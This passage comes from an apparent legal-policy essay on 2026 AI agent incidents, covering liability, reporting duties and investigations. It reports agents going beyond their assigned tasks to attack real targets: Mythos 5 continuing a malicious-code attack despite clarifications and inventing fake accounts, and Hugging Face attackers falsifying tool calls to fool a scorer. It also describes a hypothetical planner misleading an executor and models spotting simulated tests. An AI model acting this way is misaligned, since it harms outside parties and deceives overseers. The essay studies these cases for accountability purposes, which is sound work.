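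The institute and Anthropic both published longer analyses on October 23. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) focused on the attempt to get malicious code into the open-source project. They cut the transcript off just before the agent submitted the code and had the scaffold compact it into a summary. They then added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, for example that the maintainer was outside the exercise and that the attack would affect real people. With each version of the summary, they let Mythos 5 resume its task in a simulated environment and asked separate copies of the model about the situation.

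With about four clarifications, the copies answered more often than not that the attack would cause harm and was out of scope, but the model that resumed the task attacked anyway. Even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting runs in which it only prepared an attack. One of those clarifications was that the attack could not lead to the data the model was supposed to retrieve, so attacking was no longer a sensible way to do the task. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still continued the attack in three of 25 runs.

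These results are harder to excuse than Anthropic's, because the information was stated plainly in the model's own notes and copies of the model could repeat it when asked. If a person attacked someone after writing down that the victim was real, hardly anyone would accept that they didn't know. People know their own address even when they aren't thinking about it, and the law counts that as knowledge. The same reasoning applies to the model, which may not have considered that the victim was real as it acted. Across the models tested, reasoning about harm appeared in only 11–57% of the runs that continued the attack.

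For the edited runs, "it knew and did it anyway" seems a fair description. That doesn't show the same was true in July, because the original notes called the real maintainers "personas". The researchers had to remove this misleading language before they could begin. The July agent was working from a summary that was wrong about the crucial fact, and Mythos 5 had very probably written that summary itself.

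The two sets of experiments appear to conflict. Anthropic's single line about the public internet stopped the original attack completely, while AISI's 16 clarifications had no effect. This is most likely because Anthropic's line was in the latest tool result, while AISI's clarifications were in a summary that moved further back in the context as the model worked. This explanation fits the finding that reminders lost much of their effect within three turns, but nobody has tested it across the two incidents.

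Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons that copies gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and listed 15 kinds they considered plainly invalid. In 90% of answers, Mythos 5 cited a file in the project with instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have one. In 12% it cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial. All the invalid reasons supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and the model gave more of them as the attack went on. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded conclusions that let a model finish its task.

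American courts sometimes treat a person who avoided learning an inconvenient fact as if they knew it, which is called willful blindness. It generally requires that the person believed the fact was highly likely to be true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Mythos 5 comes close to meeting the first requirement, at least early in the PyPI incident. It doesn't meet the second, because nobody has found reasoning in which the model decided not to check. Bad arguments that all favor the same conclusion are consistent with either self-deception or a trained habit that involves no decision.

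Other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Of the seven models the institute tested on the replayed incident, six often continued the attack under conditions where copies said it would hurt real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, but it more often raised the possibility in its reasoning that its alignment was being tested, which may be why it behaved well. The wording of the question also mattered. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether a real person would be harmed, they found a clear gap between answers and behavior in only three models.

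In a second experiment, with 100 invented hacking exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. When it held back, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as a failure to create an account, while Claude Opus 5 mostly cited the limits of the task. Stopping because of a practical obstacle suggests that the model still intended the act, which makes this comparison among the most useful evidence of purpose in either analysis. However, the comparison describes the model's tendencies, and like all the experiments, it took place in a simulation. Simulation is a growing problem for this kind of forensic work because models can recognize it. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated. If a model correctly identifies a reconstruction as fake, rerunning the scenario reveals little about what the model would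 do to real people.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers all nine Mythos 5 runs that went beyond the exercise. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that the company considered the behavior severe and describes it as overreach and dishonesty. "Dishonesty" is a reasonable word for inventing people to vouch for malicious code. The word also implies intent, and the fake accounts prove an intent to deceive whoever was reading.

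### Agents that recognized the limits of their task

Wijk and colleagues quote reasoning in which agents that attacked Hugging Face recognized that the attack was outside the scope of their assigned tasks and joined it anyway. An agent that reasons this way lacks Opus 4.7's excuse, because it recognized before acting that its instructions didn't cover the attack.

The records also suggest that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the scoring software worked, rather than to steal an answer key. They could already work out the secret codes they needed to submit. But they wrongly believed that the software would also check how they had obtained the codes, so an agent that had seen its code too early considered itself "poisoned", and agents warned newcomers to avoid the codes. They took these precautions for days to protect a deception they hadn't yet carried out, which is about as much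 evidence of purpose as anyone could expect from a transcript.

Even so, a theft case would be hard to make. The agents copied private data but left the owner with the files, so the traditional intent to deprive is missing, though some statutes treat certain kinds of information as property. Aiming to fool a scorer is also not the same as aiming to take something from Hugging Face. And the finding that agents recognized the limits of their task comes from the ones whose reasoning the researchers quote. With about 700 attackers, an investigator can't assume that all of them recognized those limits because many did.

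### When the planner knows and the executor does not

So far the knowledge and the act have belonged to the same model. In a scaffold they can come apart. Suppose that planner P decides to settle the retailer's dispute by taking $40,000 from the payment processor's account. P has seen clear evidence that the account is real and that the retailer has no right to the money. It tells executor E that this is a test account with play money, and E makes the transfer. (The sum is far below the statutory threshold, but the question of intent would be the same with $1.3 billion.)

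A human in E's place would not have committed theft, because they would have thought the money was fake. On the executor reading, the clause would then not apply. Criminal law has long handled such cases with the innocent-agent doctrine, the rule behind the earlier example of the tricked courier. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal statutes, a person is guilty of an offense if, with the state of mind it requires, they cause an innocent person to carry it out. A human in P's place would therefore have committed the theft through E.

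The doctrine fits the wording of the state laws fairly well, because they compare the model's act with what would be a crime if a human had committed it, and a human can commit theft through another person. An investigator who favors the executor reading can use the doctrine to attribute the conduct to P without adopting the planner reading for every case.

It does require proof that P meant to mislead E, and a false description isn't enough to show that. P may have reasoned its way to believing that the account was a test account, as Mythos 5 did with the internet. An investigator could look in P's chain of thought for a reason to mislead E, such as an expectation that E would refuse. The investigator could also rerun E with an accurate description. If E then refuses, P's false description made the theft possible. If E goes ahead anyway, it was no more scrupulous than P, but by the suitcase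 argument it was still innocent at the time of the theft.

The same split can occur within one run when a scaffold compacts the context into a summary. If the earlier part of the run established that a person was real and the summary calls them a "persona", the later part acts without knowing the person is real, because the earlier part misinformed it. It seems right to treat the two parts as one actor, since the same model wrote the summary and relied on it. A man who leaves himself a false reminder so that he can later act with a clear conscience has a guilty mind when he writes it. No evidence suggests that Mythos 5 wrote its summary for that purpose.

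### Adding up what several models know

The innocent-agent doctrine fails when no single model knows all the relevant facts. Suppose P knows that the account is real but has read an outdated contract and thinks the retailer may take the money. E has read the current contract, which forbids this, but thinks the account is a test. Each model knows one of the two facts that make the transfer a theft, but its mistake about the other excuses it.

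American courts have faced a similar problem with companies. In United States v. Bank of New England (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several checks at once, each for less than that amount. The bank was required to report cash withdrawals above $10,000 but didn't report these. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was "the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees", so if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement and another knew a different part, the bank knew both. The appeals court upheld the conviction, reasoning that companies divide knowledge into compartments and should not escape liability by doing so.

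Applied to the scaffold, this collective knowledge doctrine would add P's fact to E's and find that the system as a whole knew it was stealing:

| What P has concluded | What E has concluded | Innocent-agent doctrine | Collective knowledge doctrine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real account, no right to the money | Test account | Theft by P | The system has guilty knowledge |
| Test account | Real account, no right to the money | Not needed, because E itself commits the theft | The system has guilty knowledge |
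| Real account, right to the money | Test account, no right to the money | No theft | The system has guilty knowledge |

The doctrine makes a difference only in the last row, where it is also least convincing. Knowledge matters to guilt because someone who knows what they are doing can decide against it. Neither P nor E was in that position. Adding up the innocent knowledge of enough people could make almost any large office guilty of theft. The Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit had a similar concern in United States v. Science Applications International Corp. (2010), a civil fraud case. It set aside a verdict because the jury instructions would have let jurors treat scattered pieces of knowledge as proof that the company knew its claims were false.

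Bank of New England is also limited as a precedent, because the jury still had to find that the bank had broken the law willfully. The employees' combined knowledge established which facts the bank knew. For willfulness, the appeals court relied on evidence that the bank was flagrantly indifferent to its reporting duties, including signs that employees had suspected the customer of avoiding the reports. Similarly, theft requires an intent to deprive, and connecting two models that each lack this intent does not create it.

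Deciding whose knowledge to add together is also difficult. A bank is one legal person and can arrange for its employees to share what they know, whereas P and E belong to different developers, neither of which controls what passes between them. If P and E ran on the same model, pooling their knowledge might seem more natural because the state laws treat the model as the unit, but each run would still have only its own context. A popular model may be running in a million conversations at once, and pooling would treat each copy as knowing what users had typed in all of them. If a copy then erred because it lacked a fact that appeared only in another conversation, the error could not count as an honest mistake.

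The doctrine's real justification is that an organization shouldn't benefit from keeping one part of itself ignorant of what another part knows. In the example, the retailer decided which documents each model would receive and what the models could tell each other. If anyone should answer for the combined knowledge of P and E, it is the retailer, but the retailer has no duties under these laws.

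## Rules for cases where no single model can be singled out

A report can give a state early warning about dangerous models before anyone knows which model did the damage, and a victim can sometimes win compensation without that knowledge too. But a mistaken compensation order does far more harm than a mistaken report. If developer C reports the retailer's break-in and R turns out to have been irrelevant, C has wasted a few hours, but C may go bankrupt if a court makes the same mistake and orders it to pay $1.3 billion.

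### Whether anyone reported the 2026 incidents

No public record shows that a developer reported any of the 2026 incidents under SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that none of the summer's breakouts triggered the law, which agrees with the state official's testimony about Hugging Face. A company could still have filed a confidential report voluntarily. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the web page for the yearly summaries, lists no summaries so far. The first is due in January, but it will be anonymized, so it may not show whether any of these incidents was reported.

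Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, object that a developer has to establish disputed facts before it has any duty to report, although reporting is meant to bring out such facts. The Hugging Face case supports their objection. When they wrote in July, public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, which matters to the entry on deception. OpenAI had connected the attack to its own tests by July 21, so a 15-day reporting period would have ended weeks before Wijk and colleagues published their evidence of falsified tool calls at the end of August.

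### Who should have to report

Legislators could give the duty to every developer whose model may have contributed, to whoever ran the scaffold, or to a developer that a regulator picks after an inquiry.

| Who has the duty | P, E and R at the retailer | A stranger's derivative of an open-weight model | Agents from two developers that meet online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every developer whose model may have contributed | Up to three reports, or none if no developer hears of the break-in | The base developer, which may never hear of it | Up to two reports, each covering part of the events |
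| Whoever ran the scaffold | One report from the retailer, which has the logs | Whoever ran the derivative, unless they are a criminal | One report from each operator |
| The developer a regulator picks | One report, perhaps months later | One report, if the regulator can identify the base | One or two reports, perhaps months later |

Duplicate reports are a minor problem. Three accounts of a break-in at the same company on the same night are easy to match, and the regulator could give them one incident number so that the yearly summary doesn't count one attack as three. The present thresholds are so high that there would be hardly any duplicates anyway. There would be many more if California widened the reporting duty, because a popular model may play a small part in thousands of minor incidents.

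A failure to report is harder to correct. Developer A sees requests for plans, developer B sees commands that may look like an authorized security test, and developer C sees steps to approve. If none of them has enough facts to form a reasonable belief, all three can obey the law without reporting anything to the state. Derivatives make this problem worse. A draft of California's SB 1047 would have required the original developer to report incidents affecting derivatives too, but a publisher of open weights often has no way of learning about those incidents.

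It makes sense for the retailer to report first because it knows the most. But it also has a strong reason to keep quiet, since a report could invite a lawsuit. Legislators could reduce the fear of a lawsuit by barring the report as evidence in civil cases, while leaving the underlying logs available to the victim.

A regulator can't begin an inquiry until somebody reports the incident, so it can assign responsibility only after that. California's regulator, the Office of Emergency Services, would also need new powers. The reporting section of SB 53, reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the office to review developers' reports and allows it to pass them to other parts of government. But the section doesn't give the office power to demand anyone's logs, and it doesn't require reports to mention other companies' models.

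The best arrangement would probably combine the three. Within days, the operator would send the state a short notice listing every model that ran, with a copy to each developer. Each developer would then report what its records showed. The regulator would put the reports together and decide later, if it still mattered, whose model had done what. Arnold and Llerena also suggest a simple notice followed by a fuller report, though their reason is to let companies deal with the emergency first. The EU's AI Act similarly requires deployers of high-risk systems to tell the provider about serious incidents, but lawmakers have postponed this rule along with the logging duties.

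### Compensation when several companies contributed

American courts had rules for harm with several causes long before AI. Most of these rules apply only after the victim has shown that each defendant was careless or sold a defective product, and a model's presence in the scaffold is not enough to show either.

Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the whole loss from any one of the parties responsible for it. If two careless drivers collide and injure a pedestrian, who loses $100,000 in wages, the pedestrian can collect the full amount from either driver, who can then seek a contribution from the other. In California this applies to economic losses, while each defendant pays only its own share of damages for pain and suffering. The payment processor's loss is economic, so it could collect all $1.3 billion from developer A even if a jury thought the retailer was 90% at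 fault. This helps the processor, because the retailer is unlikely to have $1.3 billion, but it is hard on A, whose claim for contribution would be against a bankrupt retailer.

The rule for multiple sufficient causes applies when each of several acts would have caused the harm on its own. For example, two people might carelessly start fires that merge and burn down a house that either fire alone would have destroyed. Neither fire passes the but-for test, but courts generally treat both as causes. The same reasoning would cover executors E and F when their commands arrived together, but it would not cover F if E's command had arrived first.

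The component-parts doctrine protects suppliers. If a company sells a standard electric motor and a factory builds it into a saw with no guard, the motor's maker generally isn't liable for the missing guard, provided that the motor was sound and the maker took no substantial part in designing the saw. A would argue that P is like the motor, and that the retailer, by letting the models run unsupervised all night, was like the factory that left off the guard.

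That argument depends on whether P is defective, because P, unlike a motor, selected the harmful act, the break-in. If P proposes break-ins in ordinary commercial scaffolds, it is defective and the doctrine does not help A. If P does so only when an operator tells it to recover the money by any means, A has a good case. A developer whose engineers helped the retailer design the scaffold would also lose much of the doctrine's protection. American courts have not settled whether an AI model counts as a product, so the doctrine might apply only by analogy.

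### Compensation when nobody knows which model acted

In 1945, Charles Summers went quail hunting with two other men. Both fired in his direction, and shot struck him in the eye and face. He couldn't prove whose gun it had come from. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), the Supreme Court of California held both men liable unless one could show that he had not caused the injury, a rule called alternative liability. FindLaw's *Summers v. Tice Case Summary* adds that the victim must show that no third person could have caused the harm.

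The rule would fit a scaffold in which either E or F broke in, the logs don't show which, and developers B and D were both negligent. It would not fit the original example, where everyone knows what P, E and R did and the argument is over how to describe it. It also would not have helped Hugging Face on July 16, when any model capable of such an attack could have been responsible.

The court reasoned in part that defendants usually have better evidence than the victim about who caused the harm. That may have been true of the two hunters, but B and D may not have better evidence, because the retailer has the record of which command ran and either developer may have deleted its outputs as a contract required. If so, shifting the burden of proof to them would decide the case without producing new evidence.

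Market-share liability extends this idea to a whole industry. In the Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the plaintiff blamed her tumors on DES, a drug her mother had taken to prevent miscarriage. Some 200 companies had made the drug, and she could not tell which had made her mother's pills. The court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the market, with each liable in proportion to its sales. The same court later held that a single company with 10% of the market did not have a substantial share.

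Justice Richardson objected in his dissent in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* that the drug companies were no more able to disprove causation than the plaintiff was to prove it. Dividing liability by market share at least made some sense there, because the pills came from the same formula and were about equally dangerous. Frontier models differ in both respects, so under the same rule a developer with 60% of the market could pay for most of the damage done by a reckless competitor, even if its own model almost never attacks anyone.

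We could use a measure that tracks risk more closely than sales do, but the choice of measure would affect how much each company owes. GPT-5.6 Sol ran about 10% of the agents whose use of the message board OpenAI traced, and about 5% of the attackers. If the two models had belonged to rival companies, the choice between these figures would have doubled or halved one company's bill. The doctrine fits best when many companies host identical copies of one open-weight model and nobody knows whose copy attacked. Even then, the victim knows who trained the model, and suing that developer would be simpler.

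### Derivatives and groups of agents

If a company fine-tunes another's base model, the victim can usually identify both companies. Joint and several liability fits well when the danger comes from the combination of base model and fine-tuning. The component-parts doctrine would protect the base developer if the base model was safe without the modification. Alternative liability might help if either company could have added the harmful tendency, but the victim would first have to show that both were careless in training the model.

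For a group of agents, the main question is how many companies ran them. OpenAI ran all 700 attackers, so a court would not need a special rule to hold it liable for their combined damage. Suppose instead that the agents had belonged to 50 customers. American law can hold people liable for one another's acts if they pursued a common plan or knowingly gave substantial help. *Orser v. George* also describes alternative liability as covering two or more people "acting in unison". The agents acted in unison much of the time, but their owners would not have known of one another and would have had no common plan unless courts treated an agent's agreement as its owner's. A company is responsible for agreements its employees make at work, but no court has decided how far that applies to an agent that joins a conspiracy on its own initiative.

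### California's ban on blaming the AI

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". AB 316 established this rule in *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which has been in force since January 1, 2026.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no case in which this defense had succeeded. Its best example was Air Canada, which told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay a customer $812.02. The committee also notes that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their case, so the law doesn't help the processor show that P, E or R caused anything.

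TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would exclude all evidence about an AI system's part in events. The California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025) describes amendments of September 2, 2025, that clarified which defenses and evidence remain. A defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and can point to the fault of "any other person or entity". In practice, a defendant who wants to shift the blame has to name another company. In the retailer's case, A can't just blame E, but it can blame developer B for selling E, or the retailer for letting E run unmonitored.

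Under California's SB 53, the absence of meaningful human oversight helps bring an attack within the reporting duty. In a lawsuit, however, the state's AB 316 does not let the defendant benefit from that absence, and the processor can use it as evidence of carelessness.

The remaining defense, that the harm was unforeseeable, will cause trouble. "Nobody could have predicted that E would do this" is close to "E did this on its own", and a good lawyer will use the first version. Unlike the second, it depends on evidence about what developers knew, such as earlier incidents and test results. After the summer of 2026, it is difficult to call a break-in by an agent unforeseeable.

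### The European product liability directive

The EU has gone further with *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which makes manufacturers liable for defective products, expressly including software, without proof of fault. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026, a date moved one day earlier by a correction published in May 2026.

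Only individuals can claim under the directive. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes, so neither the payment processor nor Hugging Face could recover its business losses this way. If the retailer were in France and E broke into a photo-storage company and erased a family's pictures, the family could claim, provided the loss cost them money, for example to restore the files.

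Once the family shows that its claim is plausible, a court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The European Union directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, add that this can include documents the defendant must compile from what it holds. That would cover a timeline of every request to E. But the rule applies only to defendants, so if the family sues B and not the retailer, it gets only B's half of the record unless national law lets it demand the rest.

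Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a court must presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, or if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. Under the directive's recitals, the second case includes products that lack legally required logging. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely, and doesn't have to explain how the model works. Defendants can rebut all these presumptions.

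This helps much more with showing that E was defective than with choosing between E and F. If each is equally likely to have erased the pictures, it is doubtful that either is the "likely" cause. The directive also has no equivalent of *Summers v. Tice*.

**Several liable parties.** When two or more companies are liable for the same damage, the family can collect from any of them, and a third party's actions don't reduce what the family receives. Anyone who develops a product for their own use counts as a manufacturer. The retailer, which SB 53 doesn't cover, may well be the manufacturer of its scaffold, with P, E and R as components. A component's maker isn't liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the whole product, much as under the American doctrine.

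These rules count against R. A court assessing a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" must consider its failure to do so. The recitals give the example of a smoke alarm, and a reviewer that approves a break-in seems to fail in the same way as an alarm that doesn't sound. Courts must also consider the foreseeable effect of other products used alongside the one in question, so C can't rely only on tests in which R worked alone.

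Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then markets it or puts it into service, counts as a manufacturer. Where product-safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the first manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and changes the hazard or increases the risk. Unlike the one-third guideline under the AI Act, this test does not depend on the amount of computation, so fine-tuning a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code could qualify.

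The modifier can avoid liability by proving that the defect lies in a part it did not affect. This is easier to prove for a car with new seats and faulty brakes than for a fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning can slightly change every weight. Modifiers and developers can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence depends on the most advanced knowledge available, so a small company cannot rely on not having read the research on emergent misalignment.

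The rule is less clear when the original developer permits the modification. A product remains within its manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" changes. A company that sells fine-tuning of its own model probably consents to the resulting changes. An open-weight license that allows modification might also count as consent, which would leave the publisher liable and let the modifier argue that it never became a manufacturer. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, so this uncertainty matters most for companies that publish weights as part of their business.

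### Investigations that do not depend on the developer

All these rules would work better if someone independent established the facts. METR outlined how to do this in a post of July 28, 2026. According to METR's *Updates* (2026), the post covers the questions an outside investigation should answer, the access it might need and how to share its findings. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the questions include which models took part, which safeguards were active, whether copies of a model colluded, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behavior. Researchers would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. For the most thorough work, they would retrain models without parts of that data to see whether the behavior disappeared.

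METR accepts that this could take weeks or months and suggests that shorter inquiries could establish basic facts sooner. The investigation at OpenAI a few weeks later fell well short of the plan, mainly because the researchers couldn't run the internal model. The plan also needs more than one company to cooperate when a scaffold uses several developers' models. To rerun the retailer's night, an investigator would need P, E and R together, and A is unlikely to hand its model to a team that B has hired.

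Investigators also need a method for sorting causes. One approach, adapted from other safety-critical industries, separates faults in the system (such as its training), circumstances (such as a malicious instruction on a web page) and errors in the agent's reasoning (such as misunderstanding the task). This suits multi-model cases because it allows for several causes at once. It works less well for conduct that looks deliberate. AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents* (2026), a catalog of such frameworks, concludes that none covers how to investigate behavior that resembles intentional action, which occupied much of the Hugging Face investigators' time.

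The obvious precedent for a standing body is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. It can demand evidence, and manufacturers and airlines help with the technical work. The board states a probable cause, but victims suing for damages can use only much of the factual evidence, not the board's conclusions. An AI equivalent could examine all three models without deciding who should pay. Companies might still resist giving it unreleased weights, and it would need strong security to protect them.

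Such a body should not also run risky tests. In the British incident, the UK AI Security Institute was the operator, and it also wrote the first account of what went wrong. The Record reported that the institute planned to commission an independent review from METR. That was the right decision, but it depended on the institute's willingness to be examined.

Duties on operators could achieve much of this more cheaply. A company that connects several models could have to record which version produced each action, keep those records where the agents can't alter them, and name a person who can stop the system. If the records were missing after an attack, a court could presume against the operator, as it can under the European directive. These duties would burden small businesses, so limiting them to scaffolds that can act on outside systems would be sensible. Most small businesses would buy a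 compliant scaffold instead of building one.

### Whether developers should answer for systems they did not assemble

The argument for holding developers responsible begins with their ability to fix the problem. If P tends to propose break-ins, only A can retrain it for every customer at once. The retailer can't inspect P's training and may not discover the tendency until it causes harm. Developers have also had warning. METR's May 2026 report, as described by The Decoder, documented 44 incidents at major companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. And developers sell these models to be built into other people's systems, so they can foresee such use.

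On the other hand, a developer cannot test every scaffold. OpenAI's preliminary finding that attacks could become far rarer in a different scaffold suggests that operators' choices matter a great deal. If A had to pay for everything P contributed to, the retailer would have less reason to pay someone to watch at night. A would also have a strong reason to read its customers' work, including the work of hospitals and law firms that pay A not to read it. A publisher of open weights couldn't monitor its users at all. Heavy liability might also favor the largest companies. One expert raised a similar concern to Fortune (2026), saying that OpenAI's call for stricter rules could create an obstacle for its competitors.

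These objections are strong against making developers pay for every system that includes their models, but weak against making them report. For compensation, a fairer test is whether the model would have behaved the same way in the kinds of scaffold its developer should have expected and tested. If P plans break-ins when used in an ordinary payment-collection system, A should be responsible, even though the retailer built the system. If P did so only because the retailer had removed its safeguards and told it to get the money by any means, the retailer should bear most of the responsibility. When both contributed, the processor should be able to recover its economic loss from either and leave them to settle their shares, because A and the retailer can agree in advance, through contracts and insurance, on how to divide such a loss, while the processor had no part in choosing the models and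 no chance to negotiate.
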